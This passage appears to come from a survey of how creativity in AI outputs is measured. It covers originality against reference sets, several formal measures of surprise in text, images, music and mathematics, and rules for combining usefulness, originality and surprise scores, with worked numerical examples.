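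The researchers also scored solutions to the wrong competition, for example by comparing a program for another type of data with the cassava notebooks. These solutions averaged 2.39, well above any score the agents achieved on their actual tasks. From this they conclude that the agents were not just producing irrelevant work. That seems right, but the test also shows that a competent answer to a different question gets the highest originality score.

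The two reference sets could give opposite results for the same work. As its runs went on, GPT-5 moved further from the human solutions while its attempts became more like its own earlier ones. In one run on the cassava leaves, its fourth attempt reached the maximum novelty score of 4 relative to the human notebooks. It then kept refining that approach until its novelty relative to its own attempts fell to 0, and its accuracy stopped improving. Boden's rule that every H-creative idea is also P-creative doesn't apply to scores like these, because the rule is about the first time somebody has an idea, and an agent can repeat an idea that no human has had.

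### The text of the web

For stories and poems, there is rarely a collection of human answers to the same prompt. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, compare a text with the web instead. Their Creativity Index measures how much of the text somebody could assemble from phrases that already exist. It starts with the share of words that are not part of any long phrase found on the web:

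uniqueness(L) = words outside every matching phrase of L or more words ÷ all words

The index is the sum of the uniqueness scores for a range of phrase lengths:

Creativity Index = uniqueness(5) + uniqueness(6) + uniqueness(7) + …

The sentence "It was a dark and stormy night, and the parrot refused to forgive anyone" has 14 words. Suppose the web contains its first seven words as a phrase, but no other phrase of five or more words from it. Uniqueness is then 7 ÷ 14 = 0.5 for lengths of five, six and seven. For a length of eight it is 1, because the matching phrase is too short to count. Over lengths five to seven, the index is 1.5 out of a possible 3.

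Checking every phrase separately would take too long, so a search program finds the longest match starting at each word and reuses the result for the next word. It can also search for close paraphrases. The reference set was RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents. A human text already on the web would match itself and score 0, so the researchers removed documents that copied, quoted or cited it from the set.

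Human writers scored 52% higher than the models for novels, 31% higher for poems and 115% higher for speeches. When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap for novels grew to 103%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. Among human books, classic literature scored 22% higher than young adult fiction, and *The Hunger Games* scored 35% higher than *Twilight*. Lu, Sclar and colleagues suggest that the classics have richer language and more complex ideas. A simpler explanation for part of the classics' lead is that people no longer write like Dickens, so his phrases are rare on the modern web.

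The size of these gaps depends on the phrase lengths used. Lu, Liu and colleagues calculated an average version of the index for film plots by people and by models. With one sample of web text and only five-word phrases, people scored 0.48 and models 0.26. With phrases of five to eleven words, the scores were 0.87 and 0.78. The human advantage fell from 85% to 12% for the same texts because almost any phrase of ten or eleven words is unique. Using a different sample of text also changed the scores. Lu, Liu and colleagues conclude that the index measures unusual wording rather than original ideas, partly because it hardly distinguished unconventional household solutions from conventional ones.

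The web also differs from a model's training data. GPT-4's training data included private material and two more years of web text than RedPajama, so GPT-4 could copy a phrase from a source outside the reference set and have it counted as original. To address this, Lu, Sclar and colleagues generated a new reference set with three other language models whose knowledge was about as recent. Against this set, human novels scored 30% higher than GPT-4's. But this comparison favors human writers, since their writing will differ from machine writing whether or not it is original.

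Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, avoided this problem by testing only models with public training data. They measured originality as the share of phrases of four, five or six words that did not appear in that data. This reveals copying that a reader might miss, such as a line of poetry they don't recognize and credit to the model. They also scored quality separately, because one model's originality score kept rising as they made its word choices more random, even after the text stopped making sense.

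The change of reference set may have reversed a finding. Lu, Sclar and colleagues reported that training on human preferences lowered the Creativity Index by 30% on average. Padmakumar and colleagues found that such training made the model OLMo 7B more original. On a poetry task, the share of its five-word phrases that did not appear in its training data rose from 41% to 71%. They suggest that the results differ because Lu, Sclar and colleagues searched the web, while they searched the model's own training data. Both results can be true, since a model may copy less from its training data while its phrases become more like what people write elsewhere. However, Padmakumar and colleagues could compare only one model before and after this training.

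Even with a complete record of the web, someone measuring originality would have to choose which texts to compare the output with. *CLIN* (2026), a method for scoring short literary texts in Persian, measures rarity in the language as a whole separately from novelty within a topic, then multiplies the two. For example, the word "perihelion" is rare in most writing but ordinary in a text about orbits.

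Gaps in a reference set tend to make outputs look more original than they are. Adding an item to the set can reduce an output's distance to its nearest neighbor or its number of unmatched words, but can never increase them, so scores based on these measures are upper limits. Scores based on averages can increase, because adding many unrelated items makes every output look more original.

### Earlier images

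Measures for generated images mostly use embeddings too. CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same space, is a common choice. *YINYANG-ALIGN* (2025) searches a database of artistic styles for the images closest to a generated one and averages the distances:

originality = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the K closest images

If the three closest images have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the originality is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.2. The paper describes this score as a measure of how far the image departs from existing styles, which is fair given the choice of database, but the score doesn't measure how original the ideas are.

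Distances in general image embeddings can also fail to distinguish a new style from a new idea. Suppose an embedding had two numbers for the subject and two for the style. A watercolor of a sleeping cat would be (1, 0, 1, 0). The same cat in pixel art would be (1, 0, 0, 1), and a watercolor of a clock made of bees would be (0, 1, 1, 0). Both have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the first picture, so the new style and the new idea are equally far from it. Real embeddings don't separate subject and style so neatly, which makes it even harder to tell from a single number which one changed.

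*Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (2026) estimates how crowded each region of the embedding space is. The researchers trained a statistical model on images from half of the competitions and used it to estimate the probability of images from the other half, scoring less probable images as more novel. This method reflects the whole collection rather than a few neighbors, but an image can still be improbable because of its subject, its colors or a mistake in the drawing. The researchers warn that the score captures only how unusual an image is, not whether it is valuable.

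A related method compares whole collections of images. *Charting the Parrot's Song* (2025) uses maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is large when images resemble others in their own collection more than they resemble those in the other collection. The paper found a difference between AI and human art with as few as seven samples, and concluded that image generators do more than recombine existing elements. But the statistic would also detect a characteristic gloss or badly drawn hands, and it doesn't score individual pictures.

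Chhetri and colleagues first tried to calculate novelty from patterns in the pixels. When this failed, they concluded that novelty depends on what an image means and how often people see such things in everyday life. They then asked a model that can interpret images to rate novelty from 1 to 100. The instructions mention how familiar the image is, but also whether its background is plain and whether it is a photograph or stylized, so style can still affect the score. The reference set is now what the model has learned about everyday life, which nobody can inspect for gaps.

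Another way to separate ideas from style is to describe the ideas before comparing them. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, which tests written plans for pictures, extracts the concept, motif, mechanism, purpose and audience from many models' responses to the same brief. It groups the recurring ones into a list of clichés. A judge then marks whether a new plan repeats, transforms or avoids each cliché. When the judge compares two models, the list leaves out both models' responses, so neither affects the standard for its own work. The bee clock would get credit for its idea, whatever the style. But the list comes only from models' responses, so an idea that is a cliché among human illustrators could still pass as new.

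## How surprise is measured

Measuring surprise requires an expectation to compare the output with, just as measuring originality requires a reference set. The expectation can be the producer's, as in Simonton's later formula, a reader's, or an expert's, as in patent law. An evaluator can also use a statistical model's predictions, which are easy to collect and can be used to score how surprising each word is.

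These four can differ on the same idea. The ant moat may surprise the person who thought of it and most readers, but not a pest controller. A language model whose training data included old housekeeping manuals may give the idea a high probability.

### Expectation and ignorance

*Creativity, Surprise & Design* (Brown, 2012) notes that designers can surprise themselves, for example by noticing an association in a sketch that they did not plan. Following Ortony and Partridge, Brown also distinguishes active expectations, which a person already has in mind when something appears, from passive ones, which the person works out only then by asking "could I have expected that?" Ortony and Partridge suggest that people are more surprised when something violates an active expectation, and that the firmness of the expectation also matters. All desks have flat tops but only some have drawers, so a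 desk without a flat top should surprise people more than a desk without drawers.

Surprise is harder to measure when a person has no expectation at all. *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* (Grace and Maher, 2015) describes an imaginary system that learns about cooking from recipes. Early on, it comes across a dish that cooks for eight hours. It gives such a dish a low probability, but with low confidence, because it has processed few recipes. Later, after many Western recipes, it predicts with high confidence that ginger goes into sweet baked goods, then comes across ginger-and-soy chicken. Grace and Maher count only the chicken as surprising and treat the slow-cooked dish as a case of ignorance. Simonton's formula instead gives complete ignorance the highest score.

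### Improbability

The surprisal of a word measures how unlikely it was, given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

The result is in bits. Suppose a language model gives three successive words the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the average is 2. Perplexity converts this average into a number of choices:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal)

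Here the perplexity is 2² = 4, which means the words were as hard to predict, on average, as if there had been four equally likely candidates each time.

Averaging avoids the problem that a long text as a whole has a tiny probability, but it creates a problem for short texts. The opening of any text is hard to predict because the model has no earlier words to predict from. This hardly affects the average for a long story but dominates it for a short one. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of whether model judges prefer predictable stories, ran into this problem. One model had completed a prompt with the single word "Silence", which had an average surprisal of 6.2 in natural logarithms (a perplexity of about 490) when scored alone. The paper therefore puts the writing prompt before the story and averages over the story's words only.

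Peng and Mao (2025), in *E.A.R.T.H*, use average surprisal to score advertising slogans. Their method uses a model's errors as starting material for creative work. LLaMA-2, an older language model from Meta, writes slogans at a high temperature, and Peng and Mao use a formula that includes surprise to pick the most promising ones for rewriting. LLaMA-2 also supplies the probabilities for the surprise score, so the score is partly circular, because a higher temperature makes a model choose less probable words. The rewritten slogans were also 48% shorter. If Peng and Mao scored them without the prompt as context, the shorter length alone could have raised the surprise scores.

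The larger difficulty is that nonsense is improbable. A page of random keystrokes would have a far higher perplexity than any poem, so the text with the highest perplexity is not necessarily the best. Whether people's ratings of sensible writing follow perplexity is an empirical question.

### Change of belief

Bayesian surprise measures how much something changes an observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability for each of several hypotheses and revises these probabilities after seeing the new thing, x:

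Bayesian surprise = sum over all hypotheses of P(hypothesis given x) × log₂[P(hypothesis given x) ÷ P(hypothesis)]

Suppose a diner is 90% sure that a restaurant's cook is traditional and gives a 10% chance that the cook is experimental. The waiter brings cod with chocolate. The diner thinks that a traditional cook would serve this 1% of the time and an experimental one 9% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the traditional cook and 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 for the experimental one, so the diner now considers the two equally likely. The Bayesian surprise is

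0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 0.74 bits

The dish had a total probability of 0.018, so its surprisal is 5.8 bits. Suppose the plate has a chip in its rim, and that this also has a probability of 0.018 whoever is cooking. The chip's surprisal is also 5.8 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because the diner learns nothing about the cook from it. Similarly, with Simonton's random number generator, only the row of nines changes what people believe about the machine.

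Bayesian surprise depends heavily on what the observer believed beforehand. A diner who thought the two kinds of cook equally likely would get 0.53 bits from the cod, less than the one who leaned toward a traditional cook. But a diner who was 99% sure of a traditional cook would get only 0.15 bits, because they would mostly dismiss the dish as an oddity. Bayesian surprise is therefore highest for an observer who has an opinion but is still willing to change it, and it falls as the observer becomes more certain than that.

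*A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* (Varshney, Pinel and colleagues, 2013) describes an early application, the IBM recipe system known as Chef Watson. The user chooses a main ingredient, a regional cuisine and a type of dish, such as a quiche. The system then generates thousands or millions of ingredient lists and scores each one. One score is Bayesian surprise, with the recipes an observer already knows as the hypotheses. Another uses the chemical properties of the flavor compounds in the ingredients to predict how pleasant the dish will smell. The researchers fitted this prediction to human ratings of 70 odors. A person makes the final choice, usually from the top ten.

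Chef Watson uses Bayesian surprise to measure novelty. Varshney and colleagues define creativity by novelty and quality, and they write that a novel artifact is surprising and changes the observer's view of the world. Their system therefore measures originality and surprise with a single number. An evaluation of all three criteria that used this number would need a separate measure for either originality or surprise, or it would count the same quality twice.

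The formula can also give a high score to a copy. Suppose an observer knows 25,000 recipes, thinks them all equally likely, and then sees an exact copy of one. If the copy makes the observer certain of that recipe, the Bayesian surprise is log₂(25,000), or 14.6 bits, the most that any dish could get. Preventing this requires a careful choice of probabilities. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) reports a mathematical proof that a system cannot increase both quality and novelty indefinitely when Bayesian surprise is the measure of novelty.

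### Distance from a prediction

A further way to measure surprise is to predict what comes next and compare the prediction with what actually appears. The comparison usually relies on embeddings:

prediction distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the predicted and the actual text

The formula for surprise is the same as for semantic distance, but it compares the text with a prediction rather than with the prompt or an earlier answer.

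*Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses in the brain* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured surprise in two spoken stories. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B each story one word at a time. At every point the model wrote 30 continuations, and the researchers compared their average embedding with that of the real continuation. Two groups of 30 people listened to the stories and moved a slider to show how surprised they were.

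For one story, the correlation between the model's distances and the listeners' surprise was 0.38 whether the continuations were 20 words long or one. For the other, it was 0.69 with 20-word continuations and −0.46 with one-word continuations, so the events that were hardest to predict one word ahead tended to surprise listeners least. Two stories are too few to establish the best length, but the result suggests that people form expectations about events more than about the next word.

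Averaging the predictions can make an outcome score as surprising even when the model often predicted it. Suppose a model predicts half the time that the hero will marry, with an embedding of (1, 0), and half the time that the hero will die, with an embedding of (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5). If the hero marries, the cosine distance from that average is 0.29.

*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by judging each prediction separately. After each sentence of a story, a language model writes 100 possible endings, and a smaller model decides whether each one matches the events that follow. The score is the share of endings that don't match. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", 45% of the predictions still failed when 91% of the story was over. Stories from *The New Yorker* averaged 0.77, and stories by highly ranked language models averaged 0.63. In the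 last fifth of the text, the averages were 0.61 and 0.22.

Sui and colleagues call this tension and distinguish it from surprise at the next sentence, because a story may have unexpected sentences throughout and still give away its ending early. Their evidence that readers perceive the same thing is limited. Five expert readers rated the tension of six generated stories, and the rank correlation with the score was 0.66, which could easily be due to chance with so few stories. Part of the gap between people and models may also arise because the predictions come from a language model, which is likely to be better at guessing the endings of stories that resemble its own.

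### Rare words and plot twists

A plot twist may barely change a novel's average surprisal, because the sentence that reveals it is often plain. Suppose a detective novel has 70,000 words, and a language model gives the killer's name a probability of 1 in 100 when the detective reveals it. The name has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, which adds less than 0.0001 bits to the novel's average per word. The word "epergne" (an ornamental centerpiece for a dining table) could easily add more, even if it doesn't matter to the plot.

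Measuring peak surprise instead of average surprise would not solve the problem, because the epergne would still be a peak. A good twist also has to fit what came before, which is what Bruner meant when he wrote that effective surprise tends to look obvious once it has happened. A measure computed forward, one word at a time, can't detect this fit, which becomes visible only when somebody looks back.

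*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) addresses the problem for detective stories. Its example is Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, in which the narrator turns out to be the murderer. The clues are all in his account, but most readers trust him and overlook them.

Suppose a murder mystery has four suspects. A reader with no information gives each a probability of 25%, so the surprisal of the right answer is 2 bits. A reader misled by the false clues may give the murderer 5%, for a surprisal of 4.3 bits. A reader who interprets every clue correctly may give the murderer 80%, for a surprisal of 0.3 bits. Wagner and colleagues prove that no single reader can both follow the clues well and be strongly surprised by the solution. But one person can be misled while reading and recognize the pattern of clues afterward. They call the difference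 the hindsight gap.

To measure this, they use language models to simulate a gullible reader, who takes clues at face value, and a more capable one. Each names a suspect after every paragraph:

surprise = share of paragraphs at which the gullible reader is wrong

fair play = capable reader's share of right answers − gullible reader's share

If the gullible reader is right at 30% of the paragraphs and the capable one at 60%, surprise is 0.70 and fair play is 0.30. A story whose culprit appears from nowhere can score high on surprise, but its fair play is close to zero because the capable reader does no better than the gullible one.

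Christie's stories about Hercule Poirot scored 0.64 for surprise, and Arthur Conan Doyle's stories about Sherlock Holmes scored 0.34. Fair play was 0.33 for Christie and 0.07 for Conan Doyle when real people took the place of the capable reader. These results match the two writers' reputations, but they come from at most ten stories each. The surprise score correlated only weakly (0.15) with how surprised people said they were. People also found real detective stories fairer and more coherent than AI-written ones, but not clearly more surprising. Wagner and colleagues suggest that a muddled story can be surprising too.

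Bissell, Paulin and Piper (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Narrative Surprise in Large Language Models*, cut off 30 amateur mystery stories before the solution and collected four endings for each: the author's, two by GPT-4o and one by a much smaller model, Phi-3. Four students rated the endings on six qualities and then chose the most surprising ending to each story. They tended to choose endings that were less predictable but more "post-dictable", meaning that the whole story made sense in retrospect. They chose the author's ending 58 times, one of GPT-4o's two endings 58 times and Phi-3's ending four times.

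The instructions may account for the difference. The students had just rated how well each ending explained the plot, so they probably had this in mind when they chose the most surprising one. If an evaluator only asks how surprising a story is, some people will give credit for a clever twist and others for a random one. The question should specify which kind counts.

### Surprise in music

In *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity*, Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) try to find a formula for each of Boden's three kinds of surprise, which they call probabilistic, hidden-content and paradigm-shifting.

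Probabilistic surprise is surprisal applied to notes, chords and rhythms. The framework's example is the chord sequence C, G, A minor, F, G, which most listeners expect to return to C. They are surprised if it goes to A minor. Suppose that in the music a listener knows, F followed by G leads to C 80 times in 100 and to A minor 10 times. The surprisal is then 0.3 bits for C and 3.3 bits for A minor. For timbre, or tone color, the framework measures how quickly the sound changes and compares this with the average for familiar music. Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody", which moves from unaccompanied voices to piano ballad, opera and hard rock, would score high.

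The framework needs an estimate of what the listener already knows. Rossignol and colleagues suggest using all the music released from 50 years before the listener's birth until now, plus some classics. For a listener born in 2000, this means everything since 1950. They acknowledge that the estimate ignores differences between listeners of the same age, such as a jazz drummer and someone who hears music only in supermarkets.

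Hidden-content surprise occurs when something unexpected turns out to fit a pattern the listener already knew, as when a pop song shifts into a reggae rhythm. It resembles a good plot twist. The proposed formula uses two models that process the piece one after the other:

hidden-content surprise = Bayesian surprise of model 1 − Bayesian surprise of model 2

If the piece changes the first model's beliefs by 0.74 bits and the second's by 0.10, the score is 0.64. But the second model's beliefs might change little because its training data included more reggae, in which case the score would reflect a difference in training rather than a moment of recognition. The researchers consider hidden-content surprise currently impossible to measure in practice, because today's music generators can't reorganize what they have learned the way a listener does.

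Paradigm-shifting surprise changes the rules of music, as the move from tonal to atonal music did in the twentieth century. Rossignol and colleagues give no formula for it, only three necessary conditions: the piece must be extremely novel, extremely improbable, and impossible for existing models to classify. They acknowledge that these conditions are not sufficient. A recording of a failing hard disk, for example, might meet all three. Whether a piece has changed the rules depends on whether other musicians take it up, which may take decades.

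None of these measures has been tested with listeners, and the researchers leave that to later work. But they cite a study in which the surprisal of music under an AI model correlated with listeners' brain activity, which gives the probabilistic part some support.

### Code and images

Rossignol and colleagues also review earlier attempts to compute Boden's criteria, with examples involving poems, music, recipes and the output of language models. They mention no measure of surprise designed for code or generated images, but such measures exist. C²-Eval uses a model's stated confidence to score surprise in programs, and Chhetri and colleagues score images for surprise, among other qualities. Other researchers have measured surprise in chess and paintings.

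Surprisal is easy to calculate for a program, because code consists of words and symbols that a language model can predict. But if a programmer renames the variable "total" to "zqx", the surprisal goes up, although the program does exactly what it did before. The method, or the fact that it works at all, is more likely to surprise programmers. An evaluator could come closer to measuring that surprise by asking for a prediction of the method first and comparing the program with it.

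Peng and Mao score their slogans for surprise, but they score the pictures that an image generator makes from those slogans for how well they match the words. A picture that interprets a slogan in an unexpected way could therefore score lower, even though it might be more creative.

### A counterexample in mathematics

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a casual post on the social network X that the Jacobian conjecture is false, as Monash Lens reports in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026). He had found a counterexample with the AI model Claude Fable 5. Mathematicians can judge how useful and non-obvious the counterexample is without any benchmark score.

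The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are sets of formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant of a map describes how it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near every point, because nearby inputs have different outputs. The conjecture stated that such a map is also reversible as a whole, so no two inputs anywhere have the same output.

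Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out the map, which has three variables. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place:

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0)

Checking this takes only arithmetic. For example, the last of the map's three formulas is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which at the second point gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as required. Calculating the determinant takes a little longer, but Tao calls the whole verification extremely quick. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified the map with the proof-checking program Isabelle.

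The map meets every requirement of the task, so in Simonton's terms u is 1. Checking this didn't require a panel of judges or hidden tests. The map settles the question for three or more dimensions but leaves the two-dimensional case open, which limits its usefulness.

Tao's post also contains an argument for non-obviousness. The map's polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have terms of up to degree 18. For it to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must all be zero, but each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 in total. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find the map. This rules out one obvious method, and the conjecture was famous enough that many experts had had a chance to find a counterexample by other means.

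How surprising the result was still depends on the observer. A mathematician who was 90% sure that the conjecture was true gets a Bayesian surprise of log₂(1 ÷ 0.1), or 3.3 bits, from learning that it is false. One who thought it equally likely to be true or false gets 1 bit. Surprisal would reflect little of this, because the map is written in the same symbols as any other polynomial.

A language model's expectations also depend on when its training data ends. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, a few days after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found and that the problem was still open. A model like this would give the counterexample a high surprise score, but it would also give one to a recent election result, because both came after its training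 data ended.

The producer's expectation is harder to establish. Filling in p and v in Simonton's formula would require knowing how readily Fable produced the map and what chance of working it gave the map before checking it. People also contributed. Alpöge's announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

The counterexample has since lost most of its mystery. Tao explains that it comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic polynomial, which usually splits into three linear factors. Any of the three can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same cubic. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric reason for one step of the construction. Someone who reads this explanation before seeing the map may well find it less surprising than mathematicians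 did in July. An evaluator who wants to score its non-obviousness should therefore ask judges what they expect before showing them the answer.

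## How three scores are combined into one

Evaluators who score outputs for usefulness, originality and surprise often want a single number to rank outputs or models. They can average the scores (adding them gives the same ranking), multiply them, or require a minimum score on one criterion before counting the others. Some researchers don't combine the scores.

The rules differ most when an output scores zero on one of the criteria. The table applies them to three made-up cases: the answer "Thursday" to the tin can question, the bridge that any competent engineer would have designed, and the ant moat. The minimum rule used in the table requires a usefulness score of at least 0.5 and then averages the other two scores.

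| Output | Usefulness | Originality | Surprise | Average | Product | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thursday" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge design | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Ant moat | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

In an average, high scores make up for a zero, so a nonsensical answer is rated almost as creative as the ant moat. Simonton multiplies the scores so that anything lacking one of the criteria gets zero. The minimum rule is strict only about usefulness, so the bridge gets some credit even though it surprises nobody. If the scores stay separate, readers can see the zero and decide how much it matters.

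All four approaches are in use. C²-Eval averages its scores, and *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) averages utility and novelty. Peng and Mao give novelty and surprise a weight of 0.4 each and relevance only 0.2. If all three scores run from 0 to 1, a slogan unrelated to the product can still get 0.8. *CreativeBench* multiplies its scores. Nakajima and colleagues set a minimum for appropriateness and then score only novelty, because they regard appropriateness as a secondary criterion that matters mostly for novel answers. *CLIN* reports its dimensions separately.

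### How the rule changes a ranking

Three models tie for first place on C²-Eval's trivia questions with an average of 37.3. The tie disappears under the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three scores. Taking the root returns the product to the original scale without changing the models' order. The table shows the three leaders and two other models.

| Model | Usefulness | Originality | Surprise | Average | Geometric mean |
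|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 70.4 | 21.8 | 19.7 | 37.3 | 31.2 |
| Claude 3.7 | 84.6 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 24.6 |
| o4-mini | 86.6 | 8.1 | 17.1 | 37.3 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.4 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 32.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | 13.9 | 19.5 | 28.7 | 24.3 |

QwQ-32B now leads easily because its originality score is more than twice that of either other model. An average rises by the same amount whether originality goes from 10 to 20 or usefulness goes from 75 to 85. A product doubles with the first change and rises by 13% with the second.

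Further down, the changes are larger. Among all 13 models, Qwen2.5-7B rises from twelfth place to third, although it gets barely half the questions right, and DeepSeek R1 falls from seventh to last. This ranking isn't obviously better, because every model's originality score on trivia is low, and small differences between low scores have a large effect on the product.

If models must reach a minimum usefulness score and are then ranked by the average of their originality and surprise scores, any of the three leaders can come first, depending on the minimum. QwQ-32B comes first if the minimum is 70, Claude 3.7 if it is 75, and o4-mini if it is 85.

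Nakajima and colleagues also compare the models without combining their scores, by finding the Pareto front. A model is on the front if no other model does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Six of the 13 models are on the front for trivia, including all three leaders. The method shows that DeepSeek R1 is worse than GPT-4o on every criterion, but it can't rank the six against each other.

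The three-way tie also depends on how He and colleagues converted their cluster counts to a scale from 0 to 100, which they don't explain. If the conversion had doubled every originality score, the averages would have been 44.6 for QwQ-32B, 40.8 for Claude 3.7 and 40.0 for o4-mini. The ranking by the product of the scores would have stayed the same, because doubling one criterion for every model doubles every product. The product therefore has an advantage over the average when nobody knows how a point of originality compares with a point of usefulness.

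Multiplying a model's average scores can still mislead. Suppose half of a model's outputs are useful but predictable, and the other half are surprising but useless. Its averages for usefulness and surprise are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25, even though no output is both useful and surprising. *CreativeBench* avoids this by multiplying each program's scores before averaging. C²-Eval's formulas don't allow that on trivia, because they use a cluster count, which describes a set of answers rather than a single answer.

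### An average that isn't one

C²-Eval's averaging rule doesn't hold for practical ideas. For example, o4-mini's scores of 57.0 for usefulness, 57.4 for originality and 46.5 for surprise average 53.6, but its published creativity score is 57.4. All 13 models have published creativity scores 2.2 to 6.9 points above their averages, so a misprint can't explain the difference. Nor can a geometric mean, which is never higher than the average.

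The published scores are most likely overall marks from the model judge instead, and if so, surprise seems to have had little effect on them. A mix of 60% usefulness and 40% originality comes within 0.4 points of the published score for 12 of the 13 models and within 0.7 for the other. The exact percentages are uncertain because the three scores tend to rise and fall together. But o4-mini scored about 57 on both usefulness and originality, so giving surprise any real weight would pull its total well below the published 57.4.

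### Adding the scores

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2022), in *DeepCreativity*, add up Boden's three criteria:

creativity = a × value + b × novelty + c × surprise

The weights a, b and c sum to 1, and the experiments use equal weights. Each score comes from a neural network trained on works from a single period. One network learns to distinguish real poems from machine-made ones, and a poem's value is how real the network rates it. Another learns to recognize styles. A poem's novelty is 0 if this network assigns all the probability to one style and 1 if it assigns every style the same probability. A third learns to predict the next word, and surprise is how much the network's internal numbers would have to change to learn the poem.

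Franceschelli and Musolesi trained the networks on 2,676 American poems from the nineteenth century and scored 23 poems from each of five twentieth-century movements. They expected the highest totals for poems written soon after the training period, because later work would be more novel and surprising but less valuable by nineteenth-century standards. Novelty rose with time, and value fell over the first four movements. The total was higher for the middle movement, Objectivism, and tended to fall after that. This roughly matches what they expected, but the test covered only a few poets per movement, and no readers rated the poems.

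*Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, by Jingyi Yang and Alexander Tuzhilin, objects that adding the scores lets something count as creative when it lacks an essential component. The objection is sound, because an exact copy of an Emily Dickinson poem from the training set could get nearly full marks for value, and so about a third of the maximum total, with no novelty.

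The three scores have equal weights, but the influence of surprise on the total also depends on a setting that the researchers choose, because that setting changes the size of the surprise score.

Sums do have the practical advantage of being less sensitive to errors than products. Suppose an idea deserves 0.9 for usefulness, 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for surprise, but a faulty measurement puts surprise at 0.2. The average goes from 0.63 to 0.67, while the product doubles from 0.08 to 0.16. Surprise is hard to measure well, so errors of this size are likely.

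### Objections to a simple product

In *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, Kim and Runco (2026) accept that creativity should be zero if a criterion is missing, but they have two main objections to plain multiplication. First, it gives every criterion the same importance, although usefulness may matter more in applied research and originality more in pure science. Second, it pushes scores down. An idea with 0.5 for both originality and usefulness gets 0.25, and a third score of 0.5 lowers the result to 0.125. Kim and Runco think that when all the scores are equal, the combined score should equal them too.

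They propose a weighted geometric mean:

creativity = usefulness^α × originality^β, where α + β = 1

With α and β both at 0.5, the idea scores 0.5. The formula can include surprise as another factor with its own exponent, as long as the exponents still sum to 1. If the three criteria are independent and every value is equally likely, about 34% of ideas score above 0.5, compared with 3% under Simonton's formula.

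The second objection makes no difference when ranking single outputs, because an equally weighted geometric mean puts them in the same order as the product. It can matter when ranking models by their average score. Suppose one model produces an idea that scores 0.9 on all three criteria and another that scores zero, while a second model produces two ideas that score 0.6 on all three. The average product is 0.36 for the first model and 0.22 for the second, but the average geometric mean is 0.45 for the first and 0.60 for the second. The choice of formula therefore determines whether the model with one excellent idea or the more consistent model ranks higher.

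*Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) points out that multiplying also makes a gain in quality count for more when novelty is high. Raising quality from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.16 to the score if novelty is 0.8, but only 0.04 if novelty is 0.2.

Lowering a criterion's exponent toward 0 doesn't gradually remove its effect. If usefulness has an exponent of 0.01, a usefulness of 0.01 lowers the creativity score by less than 5%, but a usefulness of exactly 0 still makes the creativity score 0.

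Kim and Runco use this property to separate AI creativity from human creativity. They suggest intention as an optional further factor and set it to zero for anything an AI produces alone, so every such output gets a creativity score of zero. That may be a reasonable definition, but the score follows from setting intention to zero, and no measurement of the output could change it.

### Eight postulates

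Yang and Tuzhilin start from conditions that they think any creativity score should meet, and then choose a formula that meets them. They call the conditions postulates:

1. Creativity, newness, value and surprise each have a maximum.
2. The creativity score varies continuously with the three criteria.
3. Creativity is above zero if, and only if, all three criteria are above zero.
4. Newness is zero for an object identical to an existing one and above zero for any other object.
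5. Newness and surprise are separable, so an object can have either, both or neither.
6. Newness and value are separable in the same way.
7. So are surprise and value.
8. A small change in newness can bring a large change in surprise, and the reverse.

The third postulate rules out sums. Yang and Tuzhilin's example is a keyboard with the letters in a different order, which may be new and useful but surprises nobody, since people know the letters can be rearranged. Applying the fourth postulate requires deciding what "identical" means. Yang and Tuzhilin count *The Starry Night* on a T-shirt as the same picture as the painting.

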